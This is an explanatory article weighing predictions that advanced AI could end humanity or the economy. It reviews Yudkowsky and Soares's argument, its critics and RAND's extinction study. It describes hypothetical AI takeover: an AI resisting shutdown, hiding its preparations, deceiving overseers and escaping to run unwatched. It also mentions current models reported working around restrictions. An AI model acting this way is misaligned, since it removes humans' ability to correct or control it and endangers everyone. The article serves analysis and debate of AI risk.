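# Whether advanced AI could end humanity and the economy, and how credible the predictions are

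## What the predictions claim and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people need intelligence, such as writing a program or planning a journey. Some of the people who build and study it predict that more advanced versions will kill everyone, or leave humanity alive with no say over its own future. Others expect AI to wreck the economy through mass unemployment or a financial crash. These predictions often appear in the same news story, but they may describe separate disasters. An AI system that could kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily capable, whereas a crash could happen merely because AI disappointed its investors. So it matters whether both predictions could come true in the same world, as well as how credible each one is.

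The extinction claim became mainstream on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ...", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The worry was much older, but people had found it awkward to voice, and the organisers kept the statement short to overcome this, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). An announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "into the overton window", the range of views people can hold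 in public without looking foolish.

The signers committed to little, because the sentence includes no probability, no date, and no account of how the deaths would happen or what would happen to the economy. The biggest change since then has been in what the systems can do.

### What AI can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Within a day, Lean's users and maintainers had run it through several independent checkers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct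 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Eleven days later the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had been reporting the first success against a small, weakly defended network. However, the test favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders fought back, and a setup error gave the models extra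 access at the start.

AI also speeds up the making of AI. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that this estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and dropping to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative.

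*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a smaller experiment, tests one part of research, choosing what to try next. Human experts and AI models worked on the same eight research problems. They could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI program wrote and ran the code. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, though the range of uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were so few problems. The problems also gave quick feedback and had answers that were easy to verify.

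That last condition matters because the systems are weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

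Forecasters often measure an AI system's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can finish. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Most of the disaster predictions need AI that can complete long, messy projects, so this gap is more directly relevant to them than the mathematics.

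### AGI, superintelligence and p(doom)

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Writers disagree about exactly what qualifies, so some say AGI has already arrived while others say it is years away. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to measure AGI, which scores models across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with strong results in mathematics and poor ones in long-term memory. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

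Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. It requires neither consciousness nor hatred of people. A system given a task might resist being switched off, or gather more resources than anyone wanted it to have, because doing so helps it finish the task. People disagree about whether real systems would behave this way on a dangerous scale.

An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Each generation of systems would build a better one in less time. In some models of the process, better software is enough, without new computer chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that the speed-up at Anthropic, if it compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the extrapolation naive. It depends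 mostly on the assumption that the speed-up compounds, but a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace.

The experiment on research problems gives some support to both readings. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency with computing time had doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they put that trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, had doubled roughly every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

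In the field, p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. As Axios explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some speakers mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The time span also varies, and many speakers never give one. Two people who both say "10 percent" may therefore be talking about different outcomes over different periods.

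### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the outcomes that p(doom) combines. Extinction is the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In a collapse without recovery, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment leaves humans alive, possibly numerous and comfortable, but with no real say over their future and no realistic way of getting it back. Existential catastrophe covers all of these and any other permanent loss of humanity's future.

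Evidence for one of these predictions is not evidence for another, because the obstacles differ. People live scattered across the globe, and some depend very little on power grids or world trade. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain what would kill even the most isolated people. AISI's test, for example, makes it more believable that AI could black out a city or halt a bank's payments, but it has no bearing on how the people in a remote farming village would die.

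Permanence is the hard condition for a collapse without recovery to meet, because survivors would have to be unable to ever rebuild. A recovery would still count if it took centuries or did not restore the present world's institutions or technology.

Disempowerment could happen without a disaster. Governments and firms could hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody could take the decisions back. The test is whether people can still overrule or replace the systems they rely on. This kind of disempowerment could not be detected from death tolls or damage to infrastructure. Delegation alone doesn't prove it either, because people often hand over decisions while keeping the power to change their minds.

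Sienicki and Sienicki put the point as a sum of probabilities. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation that AI brings about, and let Q be the chance that humanity, once C has happened, still avoids every one of these permanent outcomes. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

Suppose, for illustration, that C has a probability of 20 percent and Q is 95 percent. The product is then 20 percent times the remaining 5 percent, or 1 percent. Someone who accepted the same 20 percent but thought survival and recovery were impossible would set Q at zero and get 20 percent, so a disagreement about human resilience can matter as much as one about AI. The final term covers gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe, and research on pandemics or cyberattacks won't determine its value.

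### Recession, financial crisis, collapse and growth without people

The economic predictions also cover different kinds of events. A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that usually lasts from a few months to a couple of years before growth resumes. In a financial crisis, lenders fail or asset prices plunge, and credit becomes scarce. This can cause a deep recession, as it did in 2008. A stock-market crash can also do little harm to production, as in 1987.

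Economic collapse here means a lasting breakdown of production, employment or payments, far worse than a recession. The Great Depression came close. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and about a quarter of workers had no job, but output passed its 1929 level before the decade ended. Rich countries have hardly ever had such a collapse in peacetime, and even a steep fall in share prices is weak evidence that one is coming.

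If AI did most of the work, gross domestic product (GDP) could soar while ordinary people lost their wages and bargaining power, because GDP measures what an economy produces, whoever earns the income. Hinton expects something like this, and O'Neill and colleagues quote his prediction of "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". Calling this an economic collapse would confuse it with a nearly opposite outcome, in which production falls.

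O'Neill and colleagues also plotted world GDP per person under five published views of AI. One path shows explosive growth, two show only modest effects, and one ends in human extinction. They attribute the differences largely to whether a view assumes AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. Many disagreements about the economy therefore come from disagreements about how capable AI will become.

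### How the two disasters could be related

The simplest link between the two outcomes is that the economy ends because everyone dies. The clearest example is the prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their prediction does not depend on an economic mechanism, and the economy could do very well until then. The AI 2027 scenario similarly describes an economic boom followed by extinction. These predictions depend on whether AI could physically kill every human, a question studied by RAND, an American research organisation.

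An economic collapse could also come first and then kill people through hunger, failing health care or war. The Citrini scenario, in which mass layoffs reduce demand, illustrates the economic part of this sequence, as do warnings that AI could set off a financial crisis. AI would not need to be superintelligent to start such a sequence, but extinction would require many further steps.

In a third kind of future, the economy thrives without human workers, but people lose their power, an outcome called disempowerment. The argument is that employers and governments would no longer need human labour, so people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. They could later starve if nobody in charge had a reason to keep them fed.

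Finally, a single shock could hit both people and production, with neither disaster causing the other. Researchers at AI companies raised this possibility in their September 2026 warnings. In explaining the warnings, Axios described fears of AI-assisted biological weapons and of cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure. An engineered pandemic would kill people and empty workplaces in the same weeks. Depending on its severity, it might cause a bad year, a collapse or human extinction.

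The same news about AI can make one prediction more likely to come true and another less likely. If progress stalled, extinction by superintelligence would become less likely, at least for a while, but investors who had paid for rapid progress could lose heavily. Economic models and market prices that cover both growth and extinction have to measure these outcomes on a common scale. Surveys and forecasting tournaments give probabilities for some of them, but those probabilities are hard to test because no one could check the forecasts after an extinction.

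## Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

The best-known argument for extinction comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend, and Soares is its president. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, they mean a system that can out-think humanity as a whole and improve itself, not today's chatbots. They are unsure when someone will build one, but they expect it to happen eventually because some company executives openly plan to do it, the profits would be large,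 and no law of physics forbids it.

Their argument has five premises:

1. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody knows in detail how a system will behave.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the aims its makers intended.
3. A system with almost any other aims gains from acquiring resources and from resisting shutdown.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
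5. There is no second try, because the first failure would be fatal.

If all five are true, it makes no difference who builds the superintelligence or what they want it for.

### Why training might produce the wrong aims

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, starts as billions of numbers. During months of training, an algorithm runs trillions of words through the model and adjusts the numbers to improve its output. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can predict what a model will do by reading 500 billion numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call AI systems "grown, not crafted". They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can hardly predict from its DNA how the child will behave. Kraus accepts this premise. Researchers can now decipher some of what happens inside a model, but not most of it.

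Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training gives a system aims. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers events towards it and adapts when obstacles appear, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in this sense, since it protects its pieces and lays traps. Companies are training AI agents to pursue goals with less and less supervision because such agents are useful and profitable.

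Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to argue that these aims may be the wrong ones. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children. It gave humans a taste for sugar and fat because that taste led their ancestors to nourishing food. In a modern supermarket, the same taste leads people to ice cream and Doritos. People came to want something that had usually gone along with survival and reproduction, and the difference hardly mattered until their surroundings changed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. Training rewards answers that seem helpful and honest, and the system acquires aims that happened to produce such answers. When it becomes far more capable, or meets situations unlike its training, those aims could lead to outcomes its makers never wanted.

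Kraus objects that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the system on cleverly chosen cases and change what they don't like. They also work for companies that have to sell useful products and obey the law. These differences make it more plausible that training could instil good enough aims.

The evolution analogy supports the claim that training can miss its target, but it provides much less evidence about how far. People who love ice cream usually love their children too, which is close to what selection favoured. For extinction to follow, the system's aims would have to be so far off that living humans have no place in them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would probably care about many strange things, and that happy, free humans would not be the best means to any of them. This is a guess about minds that nobody has built yet, and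 the ice cream example can't show whether it is right.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI to work out how to give later systems safe aims. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve that problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. The second reply has some force. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a training method would make a superintelligence safe. Still, instead of handing over the whole problem at once, researchers could give AI systems narrower jobs, such as reading other systems' messages for signs of deceit. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

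### Why almost any aim could lead to conflict

The claim that most goals lead to resource-seeking is older than the book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out two relevant theses in a 2012 paper (Bostrom, 2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful for all of them.

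Yudkowsky and Soares give three deliberately unrealistic examples in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, another page of their supplement. One AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, another wants to fill the universe with diamonds, and a third wants its reward button to stay pressed. All three would benefit from factories, which could make computers for the first, diamonds for the second, and walls and weapons to guard the button for the third. All three would also benefit from continuing to exist. A robot sent out for coffee has reason to dodge a truck even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed. The same reasoning would lead it to sacrifice itself if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee.

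People might obstruct a superintelligence by switching it off, changing its aims, or building a second superintelligence that competes with it for resources. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the threat of a rival would be urgent, because the AI would not control when people built one. They describe the danger as indifference to people, and think it would remain if several superintelligences shared power, since those superintelligences would not want newcomers either.

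A critic can accept that resources are useful but deny that having a goal leads an AI to seize them. Some goals, such as booking a flight, are easy to complete and create no need for more resources afterward. Taking resources by force also carries risks, which may outweigh the benefit when the AI could buy what it needs. An AI could also have aims about how it acts as well as about results, such as never using a computer without permission. Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions, since it covers a wide range of goals rather than all of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares write "almost any". Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a superintelligence could in principle care deeply about people.

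Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a trained system would have a jumble of goals rather than a single modest one. If even one of those goals had no natural stopping point, more factories and computers would be worth having. They also expect the AI to prefer plans that are more likely to succeed, so even a small chance of human interference would be worth removing.

This answer works well for a system that judges every action by its results and never has enough, but less well for one that has learned limits on its own conduct. Whether training produces such limits is largely an empirical question. Researchers have recorded current models working around restrictions to finish a task, as discussed in the September 2026 warnings, but they have also recorded models staying within their restrictions.

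Even an AI that seeks power might not kill everyone. It could stop people from interfering by taking away their weapons and computers, which would disempower them permanently without causing extinction. For extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that the AI either kill people because that is a more reliable way to stop them, or use up what they need to live. In the book's story the AI does both, starting a pandemic and later covering the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

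### Whether a superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would lose to weapons whose workings it could not have imagined. An AI could also copy itself in minutes, and because the switches in computer chips are much faster than neurons, it might think thousands of times faster than a person.

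Three chapters of the book tell a fictional story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gets into biological laboratories and eventually takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that events would go this way. Soares compares his prediction to one about a chess game against grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure Carlsen would win, but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. He also thinks a real escaped AI would be quicker than Sable, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

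The chess comparison leaves out that both players start with the same pieces. Carlsen would lose to a beginner if he started with few enough, and an AI would start without an army, a factory or a laboratory. It would have to obtain these from people or through them. Kraus similarly points out that Sable's success depends on a series of human failures. Better security might have prevented the theft at the AI company and the pandemic at the laboratories. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help defend people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal either, and that the agents might cooperate against humanity.

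Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the objection that laboratory experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. They argue that an AI could run simulations, extract more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster equipment. Kraus agrees that this could speed research up enormously, but doubts that it would make Sable's most extreme invention, microscopic factories that copy themselves, easy to build, especially for an AI that is only somewhat better than people.

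The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harsher, calling the book's account of how AI would extinguish humanity weak and unconvincing, though the best attempt he has seen, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but says people who predict extinction know little about war and underestimate human beings. Soares uses the chess comparison to leave the physical means of extinction open, whereas RAND's study of whether AI could kill every human examines them in detail.

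One detail of the story has already come close to reality. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training, and Claude has now helped to prove it. But in the story the company does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and nobody suspects an AI when the plague begins. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic in 2025, and they look even less realistic now that a government institute tests new models for their ability to break into networks. A watchful world could still lose to a superintelligence, so these assumptions weaken the story more than the premise.

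### Whether there would be only one try

Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nothing about making superintelligence safe would be impossible if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He gives an example from the history of neural networks. Most networks once used a complicated function called a sigmoid, which works badly when a network has many layers. Researchers took decades to find and adopt a much simpler function that works far better, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt at a safe superintelligence to rely on methods that, like the sigmoid, are complicated and work badly.

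*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) develops the point with examples from history. Viking 1, an American spacecraft, had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna at its relay spacecraft, so Viking 1 could no longer receive a correction. A superintelligence that resisted changes to its aims would likewise leave its makers unable to correct their mistakes.

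NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth fully reproduced the journey. Yudkowsky argues that tests on weaker AI systems have the same limitation. Researchers can survive these tests because the systems cannot kill everyone, and that difference may be what makes the results a poor guide to a system that can.

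The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the idea more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024). He ties the first critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before that moment, people can survive a failure and learn from it.

Many critics hope that researchers can use that earlier period to make AI safer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that people would learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Another researcher, Sam Marks, suggested that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to catch them and try again. Carlsmith added that people might even catch an AI attempting to take over. If progress is gradual, each generation of systems could help make the next one safe.

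Yudkowsky replies with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along most of its border before the Second World War. French commanders judged that the Ardennes forest would delay an invader for at least three days, long enough to bring up troops. In 1940 the German army came through faster than that, and France fell. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion crossed the border after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions. France had also drawn many lessons from the previous war, some of which were wrong.

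The two sides agree on more than it first appears. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, his defenders said he has never denied that people can learn from earlier systems, only questioned whether they will learn enough. Other participants answered that this makes it a matter of degree, which stories about space probes cannot settle. One pointed out that a war is a single try for both sides, and that Germany's single try succeeded. Viking 1 is also a mixed example, since it landed safely and then worked for years. Yudkowsky would reply that NASA's engineers were far more careful than AI companies are, but that is a claim about the companies rather than about single tries in general.

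The participants also disagreed about what failure would look like. A badly trained system that secretly seeks power could permanently prevent people from correcting their mistake. One that cheats on its tasks or behaves erratically would do damage, but people could probably switch it off and try again.

Kraus questions whether there will be a sharp boundary between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. AI may cross such a threshold, much as human intelligence pulled far ahead of chimpanzees' when brains grew several times larger. Without such a jump, methods that worked on one generation would be more likely to work on the next. They might still fail eventually, but researchers would probably see them weaken first.

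### Which premises carry the conclusion

The premise that people train AI instead of designing it is the best supported, but it adds the least to the argument. Engineers could give a system bad aims even if they understood every line of it. Not understanding it matters mainly because it makes bad aims hard to notice.

The conclusion depends most heavily on the claims that a superintelligence would win and that nobody could correct a failure. If training often went wrong and the resulting systems often sought power, but people could usually stop them, there would be a series of accidents, some of them terrible, and engineers would learn from each one. A flawed training method leads to extinction only if people can't recover from the first serious failure. The claim about resource-seeking connects the two halves of the argument because it makes conflict likely even when the system's aims have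 nothing to do with people.

All of this makes near-certainty hard to justify. Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus calls premature. That figure requires great confidence in several disputed premises at once, though multiplying separate probabilities for them has its own problems, which relate to why the forecasts are hard to test. A reader could think each premise fairly likely, reject the 99.5 percent and still find the remaining risk alarming. Kraus takes roughly this position and considers even a small chance of extinction too high.

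### What the authors expect of the economy

None of the five premises involves jobs, wages or banks. "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy," Soares said in October 2026, according to Gioino. "I'm an AI kills all humans guy." Yudkowsky thinks economic growth will probably stay ordinary until everyone suddenly dies. He argued this in 2021 debates with Christiano, who expected AI to transform the economy over several years first.

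If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, factories and offices could be running normally the day before an AI takes over. An AI that planned a takeover would avoid alarming anyone who could still stop it. It would hide its preparations, and would have no reason to cause a financial crash or mass unemployment that might turn governments against it. It would also prefer a fast plan, because a plan that takes a century has more chances to go wrong than one that takes a week.

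Calm economic data would therefore barely count against Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary growth next year has a 90 percent chance if their view is right and a 95 percent chance if a more optimistic view is right. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should, after a year of ordinary growth, lower their confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's view from 50 percent to about 49. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't claim the calm as support either, since nearly every other view also predicts it. A boom would be little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be hostile, although it could bring one sooner by funding more research.

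Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction does not include an economic collapse before extinction, and such a collapse might even delay extinction by cutting off investment. To prevent extinction, they want an international treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus argues that visible disruption, such as job losses or attacks with AI-designed weapons, could frighten the public into demanding this kind of action. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarm may grow, but they doubt it would help much because they think humanity responds badly to shocks.

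Gioino reports that a podcast host asked Soares in October 2026 whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares said that, as things looked to him, there was, but added that he does not think the outcome is inevitable.

This estimate is a stronger claim than the book's thesis because it includes the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence in time. If Soares thinks that building one means almost certain death, his figure implies that he thinks somebody will more likely than not do so by 2036. The forecasting model that Jaffe and Sherburn updated, with a median date of late 2028, is consistent with that. Someone who accepted all five premises but expected superintelligence in 2060 would give a much lower figure for the coming decade. Soares evidently believes his estimate, since he has not paid into his retirement account for about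 ten years, but he offered no calculation for it.

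## RAND's study of whether AI could kill every human

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Researchers at RAND, which is best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, looked for a method that could succeed and published their study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three doubted AI could do it, because people are so numerous, widespread and adaptable that some would always survive. They therefore tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to the survival of the species, which one good counterexample would refute.

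The researchers then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They did not consider whether it would want to, and they did not count a disaster that ended civilisation but left survivors.

### What the researchers found

The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The warheads could not throw up as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to contaminate all the world's farmland. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such dangers, pointed out in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that the study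 still treats two routes to nuclear war as serious risks. An AI could deceive the people who control the weapons, or gain control of them itself.

The researchers found disease harder to dismiss. They thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, but to kill every human, an AI would also have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. They could not say whether this was likely and could not rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

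Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but says AI's role is unclear. Somebody would have to run a huge chemical industry without inspectors noticing what it was for, and people could attempt that without AI.

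The study therefore weakened the hypothesis but did not clearly refute it. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely difficult for an AI, but that it is not absurd to say one could. The study probably understates the danger in one respect, because it mostly examines the methods separately. It acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them, so that people who survived one would face another.

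### Why the last survivors matter most

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99 percent of people, which would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough to revive the species. Even a disaster that killed 99.9999 percent of people would leave about 8,000.

These percentages also don't show who the survivors would be. The last people alive would mostly be those hardest to reach, so a method that killed the first eight billion might fail on them. Several Pacific island countries kept Covid-19 out until 2022 by closing their borders, but nobody was trying to infect them. An AI trying to do so could look for ways in.

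A small population could still die out later. The study warns that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, even if there were enough of them to recover. The length of this danger would depend on how quickly they multiplied. Growing by 1 percent a year, 8,000 people would become 8 million in about 700 years. At 0.1 percent, which is closer to the growth rate before modern medicine, it would take about 7,000 years. Many things could go wrong in that time, though humanity has survived longer periods with small populations.

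### What an AI would need

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The objective of killing everyone.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plan.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

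Vermeer writes that an AI that lacked any one of them would fail, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

Computers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, all of which people currently supply. If a pandemic killed most of those people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the study. But the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. If it attacked before it could operate without people, it would disable itself while some of its intended victims were still alive.

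*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what it would take to remove this dependence completely. A self-sufficient population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Its machines would run the power stations, mine the raw materials, make the chips, and build and repair the robots that do this work. Cotra thinks such a population is plausible within five to ten years.

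In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, has a median forecast of 50 years and sees less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20.

Lee's argument is mostly about how slowly machines spread through the physical world. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at an American university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has since grown, but the robots are still not everywhere. To replace human workers, robots would need far more sensitive hands than they have today and would have to run for years without expensive repairs. Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed, because much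 of what workers know is not written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, and software is improving quickly. Chip companies would profit from training AI on the work of their technicians. An AI that is intelligent enough could also learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by reading about it, trying it and learning from mistakes.

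Lee's examples are good evidence about businesses, which won't buy a robot that costs more than a worker, but weaker evidence about an AI that doesn't care about costs. Lee accepts that such an AI could use clumsy robots and keep replacing them if it needed only a thousand or so. But he thinks it would need far more, because a modern economy depends on jobs in so many places, from mines in Chile to crawl spaces full of fibre-optic cable.

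### Whether an AI would have to wait

RAND's condition is less demanding than Cotra's milestone. An AI that only had to outlast the final survivors would not need to grow or make new chips, and stored parts and its own power source might be enough. It would still need machines that could make repairs and reach people anywhere on Earth, and only an economy much more automated than today's could supply them. An AI with plans for the distant future, such as calculating digits of pi forever, would have a stronger reason to wait until machines could do everything.

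The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND's researchers asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. By the same reasoning, an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

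This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single attack. But the bombing worked because a German army was already in the Netherlands, and an AI would need something comparable. The Dutch also expected to live after surrendering, whereas people who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender. The AI would have to hide its intention or keep its promise for a long time. Either way, it would depend on human workers until machines could replace them. Lee thinks an AI might be able to run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could take over, but estimates that it would need tens of millions of these people. An AI that took control early could therefore direct the building of an automated economy, but it would still need that economy before it could do without people.

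An AI could attack sooner if it didn't care about its own survival or if it obeyed a person who wanted everyone dead. Most likely, it would cause mass death and then break down, leaving nobody to pursue the survivors, unless it had started a process that continued by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI need not stay active throughout a disaster it has started. Gases that heat the planet for centuries, for example, would keep working without anyone maintaining them. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for RAND's climate scenario doesn't include operating without human maintainers. The difficulty in that scenario comes earlier, when the AI has to hide its preparations from a world that is still functioning.

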